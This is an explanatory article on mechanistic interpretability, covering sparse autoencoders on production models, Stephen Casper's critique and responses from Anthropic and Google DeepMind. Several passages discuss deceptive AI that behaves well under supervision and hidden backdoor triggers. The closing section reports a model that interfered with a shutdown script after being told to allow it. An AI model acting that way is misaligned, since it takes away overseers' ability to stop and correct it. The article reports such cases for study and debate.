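# Interpretability on production-scale language models: a test of the charge that the field studies only small models and chosen examples

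## Sparse autoencoders, features and the models they were tried on

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Early work in the field studied small networks. In 2023 critics charged that its results came from small models, easy tasks and hand-picked examples, and so had little bearing on the systems that companies sell. From 2024 onwards Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied the field's methods to much larger language models, including one that Anthropic was then serving to customers. Most of that work relied on one tool, the sparse autoencoder, and much of the dispute depends on a few measurements that come with it.

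### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, the model holds a long list of numbers and revises it in a series of steps called layers. The list at any one point is called an activation. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a bank of simple units called neurons that processes each token separately. Both read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their results back to it. Later layers receive information from earlier ones only through this stream.

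### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers can study such a network by finding what makes each neuron fire, but this works only sometimes, because a neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Attention heads, the units inside the attention block, are no easier to interpret, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers.

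The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, called a feature, that is nearly perpendicular to the others. A plane has only two perpendicular directions, but a space of several thousand dimensions has a vast number of nearly perpendicular ones. Because the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, they interfere, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

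Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to observe superposition directly. In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from most inputs, the network stored more than two, with some interference between them. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and a nonlinear step afterwards can filter out the faint noise that remains.

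These were toy networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the findings would generalise to real ones. Sharkey and colleagues still leave open whether superposition is true of real networks or just a useful way to think about them. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Tom Henighan compares superposition with caloric theory, which wrongly described heat as a self-repelling substance but led Sadi Carnot to results that physicists still accept.

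### The sparse autoencoder

If a model does store its concepts this way, the task is to recover the directions. Dictionary learning is the general name for finding a large set of directions such that each activation is a sum of a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this approximately, with a small two-layer network that learns to rebuild activations. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a value for each of $F$ features:

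$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature value by that feature's direction, $\mathbf{d}_i$, and adds up the results together with a constant bias, $\mathbf{c}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

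Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \left( f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_F\| \right)$$

The squared difference between the activation and its copy is the reconstruction error. The sum after it is the L1 penalty, which increases with feature activity and is scaled by $\lambda$. The penalty also depends on the length of each direction, because otherwise training could reduce it by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions to match.

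A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the dictionary has three directions of length one: (1, 0) for "bridge", (0, 1) for "San Francisco" and (0.6, 0.8) for "Golden Gate Bridge". Let the encoder rows be (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with all biases zero. For the activation (3, 4), the rows give −1, −2 and 5, and ReLU sets the two negative values to 0. The decoder then computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reproduces the activation exactly with one active feature.

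The general features could have produced the same copy, as 3 × "bridge" plus 4 × "San Francisco". With $\lambda = 1$ that gives a loss of 7, against 5 for the single specific feature, so training favours the specific one. If the activation shifts to (3.2, 4), "Golden Gate Bridge" at 5 misses by 0.2 in one coordinate, for a total loss of 0.04 + 5 = 5.04. Adding "bridge" at 0.2 removes the error but raises the loss to 5.2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, using both features gives the lower loss, 0.52 against 0.54 for one. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines how many features a dictionary will use to describe a given activation.

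Both descriptions of (3, 4) are exact, and nothing in the activation favours one over the other. Bricken and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in a real model when they found over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical prose. They suspected that the model does to some extent store these combinations of word and context separately, but acknowledged that the L1 penalty might be making the dictionary favour them too much.

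The penalty also shrinks feature values. At $\lambda = 1$, setting "Golden Gate Bridge" to 4.5 instead of the correct 5 gives a loss of 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75, while the correct value gives a loss of 5. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided this shrinkage on OpenAI's GPT-4 by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest feature values for each token, a rule known as TopK. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used JumpReLU, which sets feature values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, and penalised the number of active features directly.

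### Measuring a dictionary

Researchers have no agreed test of a good dictionary, so they report several numbers. One is L0, the average number of active features per token. A low L0 makes each activation easier to interpret. Another is variance explained, which compares the dictionary's reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the dictionary's error is 30% of the error from guessing, it explains 70% of the variance.

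A third measure is the number of dead features, the dictionary entries that never activate on a large sample of text. They use computation but represent nothing. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both used a sample of 10 million tokens, while Bricken and colleagues used 100 million examples. Rare features are more likely to activate in a larger sample, so the shares of dead features in different studies are only roughly comparable.

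The most demanding test of a dictionary measures how well the model still works with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of the original activation. The researcher makes this swap at one layer, runs the remaining layers, and records how much the model's loss rises. Loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Variance explained is a poor substitute for this test. Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries for the residual stream left about as much variance unexplained as dictionaries for attention and MLP outputs, yet raised the loss more. They suspect this is because a single attention or MLP block contributes only a small part of the stream, so an error in reconstructing its output does limited harm, whereas an error in the stream itself affects everything downstream.

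Many studies compare the rise in loss from using a dictionary's reconstruction with the rise from replacing the activation with zeros. If the loss is 2.0 normally, 6.0 with zeros and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the dictionary has recovered 90% of the loss. Yet a rise of 0.4 may be the difference between a strong model and a much weaker one. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a bad dictionary scores well on this measure. They prefer to estimate how much training compute a model would need to reach the degraded loss. Their largest GPT-4 dictionary recovers 98.2% of the loss, but the degraded loss matches that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

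All these numbers move together when $\lambda$ changes, so a dictionary can be made easier to read by letting it leave more out. Anthropic published a set of runs, each with 131,072 features, on a four-layer model. For one layer of the residual stream, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut the active features from about 82 per token to about 9 and the share of loss recovered from 96% to 84%.

### Checking what a feature means

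None of these figures shows that a feature's label is correct. One of two common checks is steering, also known as clamping, in which researchers force a feature to a chosen value while the model runs and see how the output changes. This check is useful because an SAE is trained only on activations and might pick up patterns in the text that the model never uses. If forcing a feature changes the output as expected from its label, the model is at least sensitive to that direction.

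Nobody can read millions of features by hand, so automated interpretability uses a language model to describe them. The model sees examples of text on which a feature fires and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict where the feature will fire on new text, and the score measures how closely the predictions match where the feature actually fires. These scores can be too high. Gao and colleagues recall a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" scored well despite being far too broad. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

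### The one-layer study of October 2023

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied these ideas together to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, about the smallest language model that still posed the problem. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from that MLP, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They studied a dictionary of 4,096 features in detail, and 168 of those features were dead.

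Their clearest case was a feature for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, and 98% when it fired strongly. No neuron was equivalent to the feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the team held the feature at its highest observed value after a string of numbers, the model's output changed to Arabic script. A second model, which differed only in its random starting point, yielded a nearly identical feature.

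The paper describes the features in this part as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", and it also reports tests meant to cover the rest. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored a random set of 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which, using text from the whole range of activation strengths and not just the strongest examples. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. An outside scorer and a larger sample would have been better, but the lack of them probably doesn't explain so wide a gap. In an automated test, Claude used descriptions to guess which tokens each feature or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%.

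To check that the features came from what the model had learned and not just from patterns in the text, the team also shuffled the model's weights at random and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of the new features were for single tokens, and there were others the team could find no sensible interpretation for.

The 4,096-feature dictionary recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP provided, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the core result on an open one-layer model. He found a significant fraction of the features interpretable, but more than half were in a cluster of features that almost never fired and that he could not interpret.

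Scaling sparse autoencoders to a large model was a financial problem as well as a scientific one. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a dictionary with 100 features per neuron, for a single MLP layer of width 10,000, would have about 20 billion parameters. They thought training one could plausibly cost more than training the model it was meant to explain.

### From one layer to production models

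The first dictionaries for large models appeared within eight months. Later work added transcoders, which are sparse networks that approximate a layer's computation, and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. Anthropic used both on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Google DeepMind released dictionaries for its open-weight Gemma models, whose parameters anyone can download.

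| Date | Project | Model studied | What the researchers trained or used |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, Anthropic | One-layer research model | SAEs on its only MLP |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues, Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model | Three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer |
| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues, OpenAI | GPT-4, with GPT-2 small for comparison | SAEs on the residual stream, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 |
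| August 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Gemma 2, open-weight, in 2B, 9B and 27B sizes | Over 400 SAEs, covering every layer of the 2B and 9B models and three layers of the 27B |
| March 2025 | Circuit tracing, Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model | Transcoders and attribution graphs |
| December 2025 | Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, open-weight | A second open suite |

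The models in the table were never all at the frontier, and as of October 2026 none of them is. Claude 3 Sonnet, released on 4 March 2024, was the middle model of Anthropic's range. All three companies have since released far more capable systems. The older results may not carry over to these systems with dictionaries of the same size, because Gao and colleagues found that larger models within the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. Researchers also still study small models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) examines SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, among others.

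## The critics' case: small models, easy tasks and chosen examples

The fullest version of the critique came from Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT. On 9 February 2023 he began a series of twelve posts with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (scasper, 2023), in which he cited a dataset of 5,199 interpretability papers and asked why the field had produced so few useful tools for engineers. Casper treats AI safety as an engineering problem. A model can pass every test and still have learned something dangerous, so researchers want tools that reveal what is happening inside it. Those tools will only help if they work on deployed systems.

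On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), host Daniel Filan asked Casper why he put so little emphasis on basic science. Casper answered partly that if very powerful systems may arrive soon, and researchers will want to examine them with interpretability tools, many people should already be working on applications.

### Casper's four charges

Casper wrote before Anthropic published its first dictionaries, so he criticized studies of image classifiers and small transformers. He made four charges and thought at least one applied to each study he named.

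Casper's first criticism was cherry-picking. His example was feature visualisation, a method that generates an image to excite a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Chris Olah and colleagues opened a well-known 2017 article on the method with images that are easy to describe. Casper told readers to look at random images from OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of such visualisations, and showed several that were much harder to interpret. The 2017 article also described one neuron as responding to cats, foxes and car hoods, though Casper thought the hoods looked more like pool tables. Olah and colleagues supported their reading with real images that excited the same neuron. Casper asked why researchers shouldn't just use the real images, and cited an experiment by Borowski and colleagues (2020) in which people predicted a neuron's responses better from real images than from generated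 ones.

One reader replied that generated images can reveal what a neuron responds to when real images are ambiguous, and Casper agreed that the two kinds work well together. He also didn't object to striking examples that help readers' intuition, and admitted to using flattering ones in his own papers. But he worried that if researchers judge methods by their best results, the field will end up with methods that do well in the best case, while safety depends on the average and worst cases.

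The second charge was that researchers chose toy models and toy tasks. Casper accepted that Olah's group had argued thoroughly for its account of curve-detecting neurons, but he considered curve detection a very simple task. When a task has a simple solution, a person can guess the mechanism and then look for it. People use neural networks for problems they can't write a program to solve, so Casper expected this advantage to disappear in the cases that mattered. He also expected dangerous failures in advanced systems to have complicated causes. Researchers also didn't explain in their papers why they had picked a particular task, so readers couldn't tell whether they had tried others and dropped them.

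Casper's third charge was that the studies relied on experts to examine a network by hand and propose an explanation of how it worked. He considered this the hardest step, comparable to writing a program from examples of its behaviour, and doubted that people could keep doing it as networks grew. Researchers had discussed automating it for years but had made little progress. Casper thought such automation was the only kind of mechanistic work that the AI safety community should prioritise. A reader found that too strict, because people could stay involved as long as their labour grew far more slowly than the network. Sparse autoencoders and automated interpretability have since taken over part of this step.

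The last charge was that mechanistic interpretability had produced no competitive tools for real problems. Casper complained that researchers often judged an interpretation by how convincing it seemed. He pointed to a 2022 experiment in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic claimed to have trained a more interpretable network, on the grounds that people found it easier to form hypotheses about its neurons. He was also unimpressed when researchers found a part of a network that performed some task, because Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) had shown that just deleting the parameters that don't help with a task can leave a network that performs it.

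Casper wanted benchmarks that measure whether a tool helps people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, change that behaviour, or replace the model with a simpler equivalent. The tool would also have to match or beat a simpler or established method on the same task.

He called exploratory work good and necessary, and said that mechanistic research had been foundational to his own thinking. He wrote that two of the studies he criticised left little room for doubt about how their networks worked. But he objected that exploration took up most of the field's effort, often without a clear account of how it would lead to something useful.

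Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggested one such account in a comment. He said the lack of tools wouldn't be worrying if a sound plan depended on components that researchers were still building. Casper asked for an example. Neel Nanda offered superposition, which he thought Anthropic's team had to understand before it could properly study how language models work.

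### Challenges with the task fixed in advance

Casper calls a result a "streetlight demonstration" if it is shown where a method happens to work rather than on a task fixed beforehand. The term comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. In February 2023, Casper set two challenges to prevent such demonstrations. For each, he trained a small network on labels from a secret rule and asked solvers to recover the rule from the network. He described the results in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*.

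The first network classified images of handwritten digits. The secret rule labeled an image 1 if it was very close to or very far from one reference image, and 0 if it was in between. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn showed that the network had learned to detect both the reference image and its opposite. Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability because nobody had chosen the task to suit the method.

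The second network was trained to label pairs of numbers according to a rule that combined powers, square roots and remainders. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network reached its answers but didn't recover the rule, and argued that recovering it from the network wasn't feasible. The network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby ones, without a neat algorithm. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" and warned that researchers who study only tasks with tidy solutions may come to believe that networks generally learn tidy algorithms. If networks mostly interpolate, a search for such algorithms will often fail on tasks that weren't chosen for having tidy solutions.

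Casper admitted that both networks were toys, so the challenges tested the choice of task but not the size of the model. The first challenge was also easier than he intended. He had supplied the reference image as a hint, and one person found the rule only by experimenting with the model's inputs and outputs. A reader defended toy problems more generally, arguing that they take few resources, that they isolate one difficulty at a time, and that researchers can discard any solution that fails on larger models.

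### Ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper

On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain, with a probability for each. Templeton and colleagues published their work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, later that month, and Casper compared it with his list the same day.

| Prediction | Probability | In the paper, by Casper's reckoning | Points |
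|---|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Streetlight edits: researchers turn chosen features up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A chosen proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning through small changes to the autoencoder, with better results than existing low-cost methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
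| "Passive scoping": the model loses unwanted abilities when it runs through an autoencoder whose training data didn't exercise them | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the autoencoder's training data included | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Finding and fixing a new bug that the training data did not include | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Detecting anomalies without training for the purpose | 15% | No | −0.15 |
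| Training the model to withstand hostile changes to its features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Arbitrary edits, not picked to suit the available features | 5% | No | −0.05 |

Where $p$ was his probability, Casper gave the paper $1 - p$ points for each item it contained and $-p$ for each item it did not:

$$(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) - (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = -0.74$$

He concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations. The score is the number of items in the paper (3) minus the number he expected (3.74, the sum of his probabilities), so the shortfall was mild. If the seven missing items were independent, the chance that none would appear was about one in three by his own probabilities. He had also said beforehand that two of the seven, the fine-tuning and the passive scoping, wouldn't count as interpretability even if they worked.

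The kinds of experiment in each group matter more than the score. Casper had noted in advance that researchers had already done the first three kinds elsewhere, and that none of these experiments could show that sparse autoencoders were competitive with other techniques. When a reader asked whether Anthropic's steering experiments counted as a practical task, he objected that Anthropic had not started from a predetermined set of edits or compared its edits with those that other methods could make. He acknowledged that a fair comparison would be difficult because a sparse autoencoder needs so much computation before the first edit.

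Casper praised the experiments as brilliant but accused Anthropic of overselling them. He began to wonder whether the team's agenda was "safety washing", in which a company gets credit for safety work that has little practical benefit. He also worried about policymakers, because the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had claimed in a policy submission that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. Casper thought Anthropic's publicity had contributed to such misconceptions. A reader blamed Andreessen Horowitz instead, since Anthropic's researchers had said publicly that much remained unsolved. Casper agreed that they had, but still thought broad claims about interpretable features encouraged the mistake.

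In the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, traders bet on whether anyone would publicly achieve eight of the ten within another year, by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet or better. Three already counted, so researchers needed five more. In the spring of 2025 traders put the chance at 16%, and on 2 June the market resolved to "no".

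This was a small play-money market, and its creator presumed that nobody had reached the target, then invited objections. The target was also hard to reach. Casper's own probabilities for the seven harder items added up to only one expected success, so a "no" is compatible with real progress on several of them.

### Five tiers of rigour

Later in 2024 Casper ranked interpretability research in five tiers:

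1. Pontification: researchers claim to have interpreted a model on the strength of a plausible story.
2. Basic science: they use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and it comes true.
3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations: they accomplish a useful type of task, but on a toy problem or a chosen case.
4. Useful engineering: they show convincingly that interpretability does a useful task better than other techniques, or does one that other techniques can't.
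5. Net safety benefit: they show that the tool is useful and does more to reduce risk than to make AI more capable.

Casper ranked several recent projects high among the streetlight and toy demonstrations. One was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic had steered to talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. In another, Marks and colleagues (2024) removed a known gender bias from a small transformer. The bias was a toy problem, but they removed it without using labels that distinguished it from the real task. Casper liked this because people who test a real system may not know in advance what they are looking for.

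He thought useful engineering had only just begun. As an example, he cited Schut and colleagues (2023), who extracted new chess concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero and taught them to expert players. He knew of nothing that had shown a net safety benefit.

By this time Casper thought that mechanistic interpretability might be close to practical use. He made eight new predictions about the next paper on sparse autoencoders from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would count a result only if it was competitive with suitable baselines. He gave a 60% chance that the paper would report repairing a harmful behaviour included in the autoencoder's training data, and no more than 20% to any of the other predictions. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that "the next paper" was a poor deadline, because it depended on how a team divided its results for publication.

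### Other objections

Casper mainly asked whether anyone had shown the tools to be useful. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, doubted that some of the plans for using them made sense. He was most confident in his criticism of enumerative safety, the idea that researchers could list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. A feature for guns, for example, could mean that the model is dangerous or just that it can recognise a gun. Segerie argued that danger comes from high-level abilities such as hacking, which a list of individual features won't reveal.

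Segerie was equally doubtful about using interpretability to catch deception. Following an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, he pointed out that a deceptive model need not be planning anything when researchers examine it. It might behave well under supervision as a general strategy and form a plan only when an opportunity arises. He thought researchers were far more likely to discover deception through ordinary prompting.

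Segerie later conceded that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he no longer felt sure that enumerating features was hopeless. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat more classical ones on a realistic task outside interpretability. He also considered a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. If the text used to train the autoencoder never set off the trigger, he expected the autoencoder to learn no feature that would reveal the deception.

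In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott question whether a large model can have a usable explanation. An advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, they point out, whereas a person can work with about a paragraph at a time. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. Any explanation short enough to use must therefore leave things out, and they expect it to omit the unusual cases, where risks often arise.

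This argument is strong against a complete account of a model but weaker against a partial one, because an explanation of a single behaviour could be short even if the model is enormous. Unusual cases remain a concern, since an auditor would need to know when the short explanation stops working.

For evidence on large models, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. The researchers spent months identifying a group of components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The study supports the complaint about human labour, but it also shows that the field was already studying large models in 2023. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, a top-down approach that studies patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop that approach, so he has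 a stake in the comparison.

### Five charges that need different evidence

The small-model critique combines five charges, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. For instance, a method might work on a very large model and still lose to a simpler technique.

- The methods fail at size. Casper's complaints about toy models and human labour belong here. Features that people can interpret in a production model, found at a cost that a laboratory can afford, would count against the charge. Segerie noted that even Anthropic's large study used Sonnet and not the larger Opus.
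- They capture too little. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, argued that existing work failed to explain much of models' performance, even though the early dictionary results were encouraging. The relevant evidence is how much a model's loss rises when it runs on a dictionary's reconstructions.
- The examples are chosen. More striking examples can't answer this, however large the model. Random samples can, and so can tasks that someone else sets in advance.
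- Simpler methods do as well. Only a comparison with good baselines on the same task can settle this, and a successful steering demonstration without one leaves the question open.
- Outsiders cannot check. Casper complained that Anthropic's interpretability work doesn't go through peer review, and outsiders can't download Claude's parameters to repeat the experiments. One reader who defended the Claude 3 Sonnet paper made a related point in Anthropic's favour: independent researchers could run some of the tests that Casper wanted, but they couldn't run the scaling experiment.

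## The laboratories' case: size was the main doubt, and small models still teach

Anthropic and Google DeepMind answer the critics differently. Anthropic's researchers thought the doubt about model size had to be settled first, and they still hope to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team has given up that hope and moved closer to Casper's position, judging methods by the problems they help solve. Both groups also have reasons to keep working on small models.

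### Why Anthropic went for size first

In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah described the current research of the company's interpretability team as foundations. The team, which had not yet published any dictionaries, was trying to resolve superposition first and would address other challenges, especially scalability, later.

On this view, it made little sense to compare sparse autoencoders with rival tools before anyone knew whether they worked on a large model. There was good reason to doubt that they would, since Bricken and colleagues had already warned about the cost and nobody knew how a model's size would affect the features. A reader who defended the Claude 3 Sonnet paper against Casper could imagine that the method might do worse on large models because it needed further optimisation, or better because fewer concepts would be in superposition.

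The same reader's reasoning supports Anthropic's decision to begin with the scaling experiment, because outsiders couldn't run it. This is a good defence of the order of the work, but outsiders can't compare sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on Claude either, so Anthropic also has to make that comparison if it matters for production models. The reader also said they would be more likely to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year in evaluating the robustness of its approach.

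### Olah's five hurdles

Two months after the Sonnet paper, Olah took stock in "The Next Five Hurdles" (July 2024), one of the informal notes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. A year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem, followed by scalability. By scalability he meant something different from what worried Casper: how to turn a very large number of understandable pieces into an understanding of the whole model. He now thought researchers had made very significant progress on superposition, and he listed five hurdles that remained:

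1. Missing features. A dictionary finds only some of a model's features.
2. Cross-layer superposition. A model may spread a feature over several layers, so a dictionary trained on one layer would capture only part of it.
3. Attention superposition. Attention heads may share out their work, so that no single head performs a recognisable task.
4. Interference weights. Because features overlap, a model's parameters appear to connect features that have nothing to do with each other.
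5. Zooming out. A full list of features and connections would be far too long to read, so researchers need a way to get from the details to an account of the whole.

Olah estimated the size of the first hurdle in a companion note. Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah assumed at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. He compared the missing features to dark matter. Each would occur so rarely in text that researchers might never recover it without a far more efficient method.

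The estimate assumes that a model has a separate feature for each coffee shop. It might instead represent a shop as a combination of more general features, just as "bridge" and "San Francisco" could together represent the Golden Gate Bridge. Far fewer features would then be missing.

The fourth hurdle is easiest to see with three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. If a layer passes them on unchanged, each feature should connect only to itself. But an analyst who calculates the connections from their directions gets 1 between each feature and itself and −0.5 between every pair, as if each feature suppressed the other two. With millions of features, false connections like these could hide the real ones.

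Attribution graphs avoid much of this problem because they cover one prompt at a time and leave out features that aren't active on it. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, give this as their main motivation for studying such graphs. They also call interference weights a central issue for explaining a model's behaviour beyond a single example.

Olah was still optimistic. Superposition had delayed most of the work that came after it, but researchers could tackle the five hurdles in parallel. He would count a mechanistic understanding of the network as success, though he didn't say how complete it had to be.

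One sceptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* suggested that an explanation should cover about 99% of a large model's performance. By the sceptic's rough calculation, an explanation that covered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5, and so might leave out whatever made GPT-4 more dangerous. Another participant found this compelling but replied that the important differences probably lie in a few places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. An explanation that covered those places could be useful even if it covered much less of GPT-4's overall performance, but researchers would have to know that it covered them.

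### Amodei's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set dates for the programme. He wanted a "brain scan" for advanced models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that users could exploit to get around safeguards. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem through training, and scan it again. He expected such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to release its most capable models.

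He said Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool, even for very advanced AI, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. That is several years after the company's goal, and after 2026 or 2027, when he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

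Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. At a billion, the features found would be about 3% of the total. His count is more than twice Olah's for the same model, probably because it includes dead features. He conceded that a gap remained between the theory and its practical value, which is close to Casper's complaint. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject, since he said Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage over competitors.

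It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal, because nobody has a full list of the problems in a real model, so nobody can calculate what counts as "most" of them. Anthropic researchers have begun to plant flaws in models and count how many their colleagues find, but flaws that arise by accident may be harder to detect.

In September 2026 Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He named interpretability among the kinds of work that would benefit from the extra time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

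### Google DeepMind's change of course

Neel Nanda, who had replicated Anthropic's one-layer result, runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He used to hope that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models. By July 2025, when he recorded an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he no longer saw a path to a deep and reliable understanding of what the models are thinking. Wiblin summarized the change in Nanda's expectations as going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

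Nanda thought the technical and practical barriers were too great to overcome before competition pushed companies to deploy AI at or above human level. He also doubted that any method could provide the certainty people wanted from interpretability. Wiblin said that if researchers understood 90% of a model, deception could still be hidden in the other 10%. Nanda recommends using several imperfect safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses.

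Nanda also warned that researchers can easily misread their own results. David Bau's group had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, which suggested that the researchers had replaced the stored fact. But if a user said "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model also answered Rome. Nanda argues that the edit left the old fact in place and drowned it out with a much stronger signal. He still thinks the work advanced the field. But the difference between removing knowledge and suppressing it matters if a company wants to release a model with no knowledge of bioweapons, because people with full control of a model can fairly easily undo suppression.

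Sparse autoencoders had been the field's biggest bet, but according to Wiblin's summary of the interview, they didn't live up to initial expectations. In March 2025 Nanda's team deprioritized basic research on them after probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, did better in its tests. The team didn't abandon the tool entirely, and Google DeepMind released a second suite of dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2, that December. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a personal post by a member of the team, questions the underlying theory that features are the basic units of a model's computation.

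Nanda now prefers to start with the simplest technique and use a more elaborate one only if that fails. His example is a case of apparent self-preservation, in which a model working through maths problems interfered with a script that would shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. A colleague of Nanda's read its chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes as it works towards an answer. The model had reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from finishing the problems, or that the script might be a puzzle its operator wanted it to solve.

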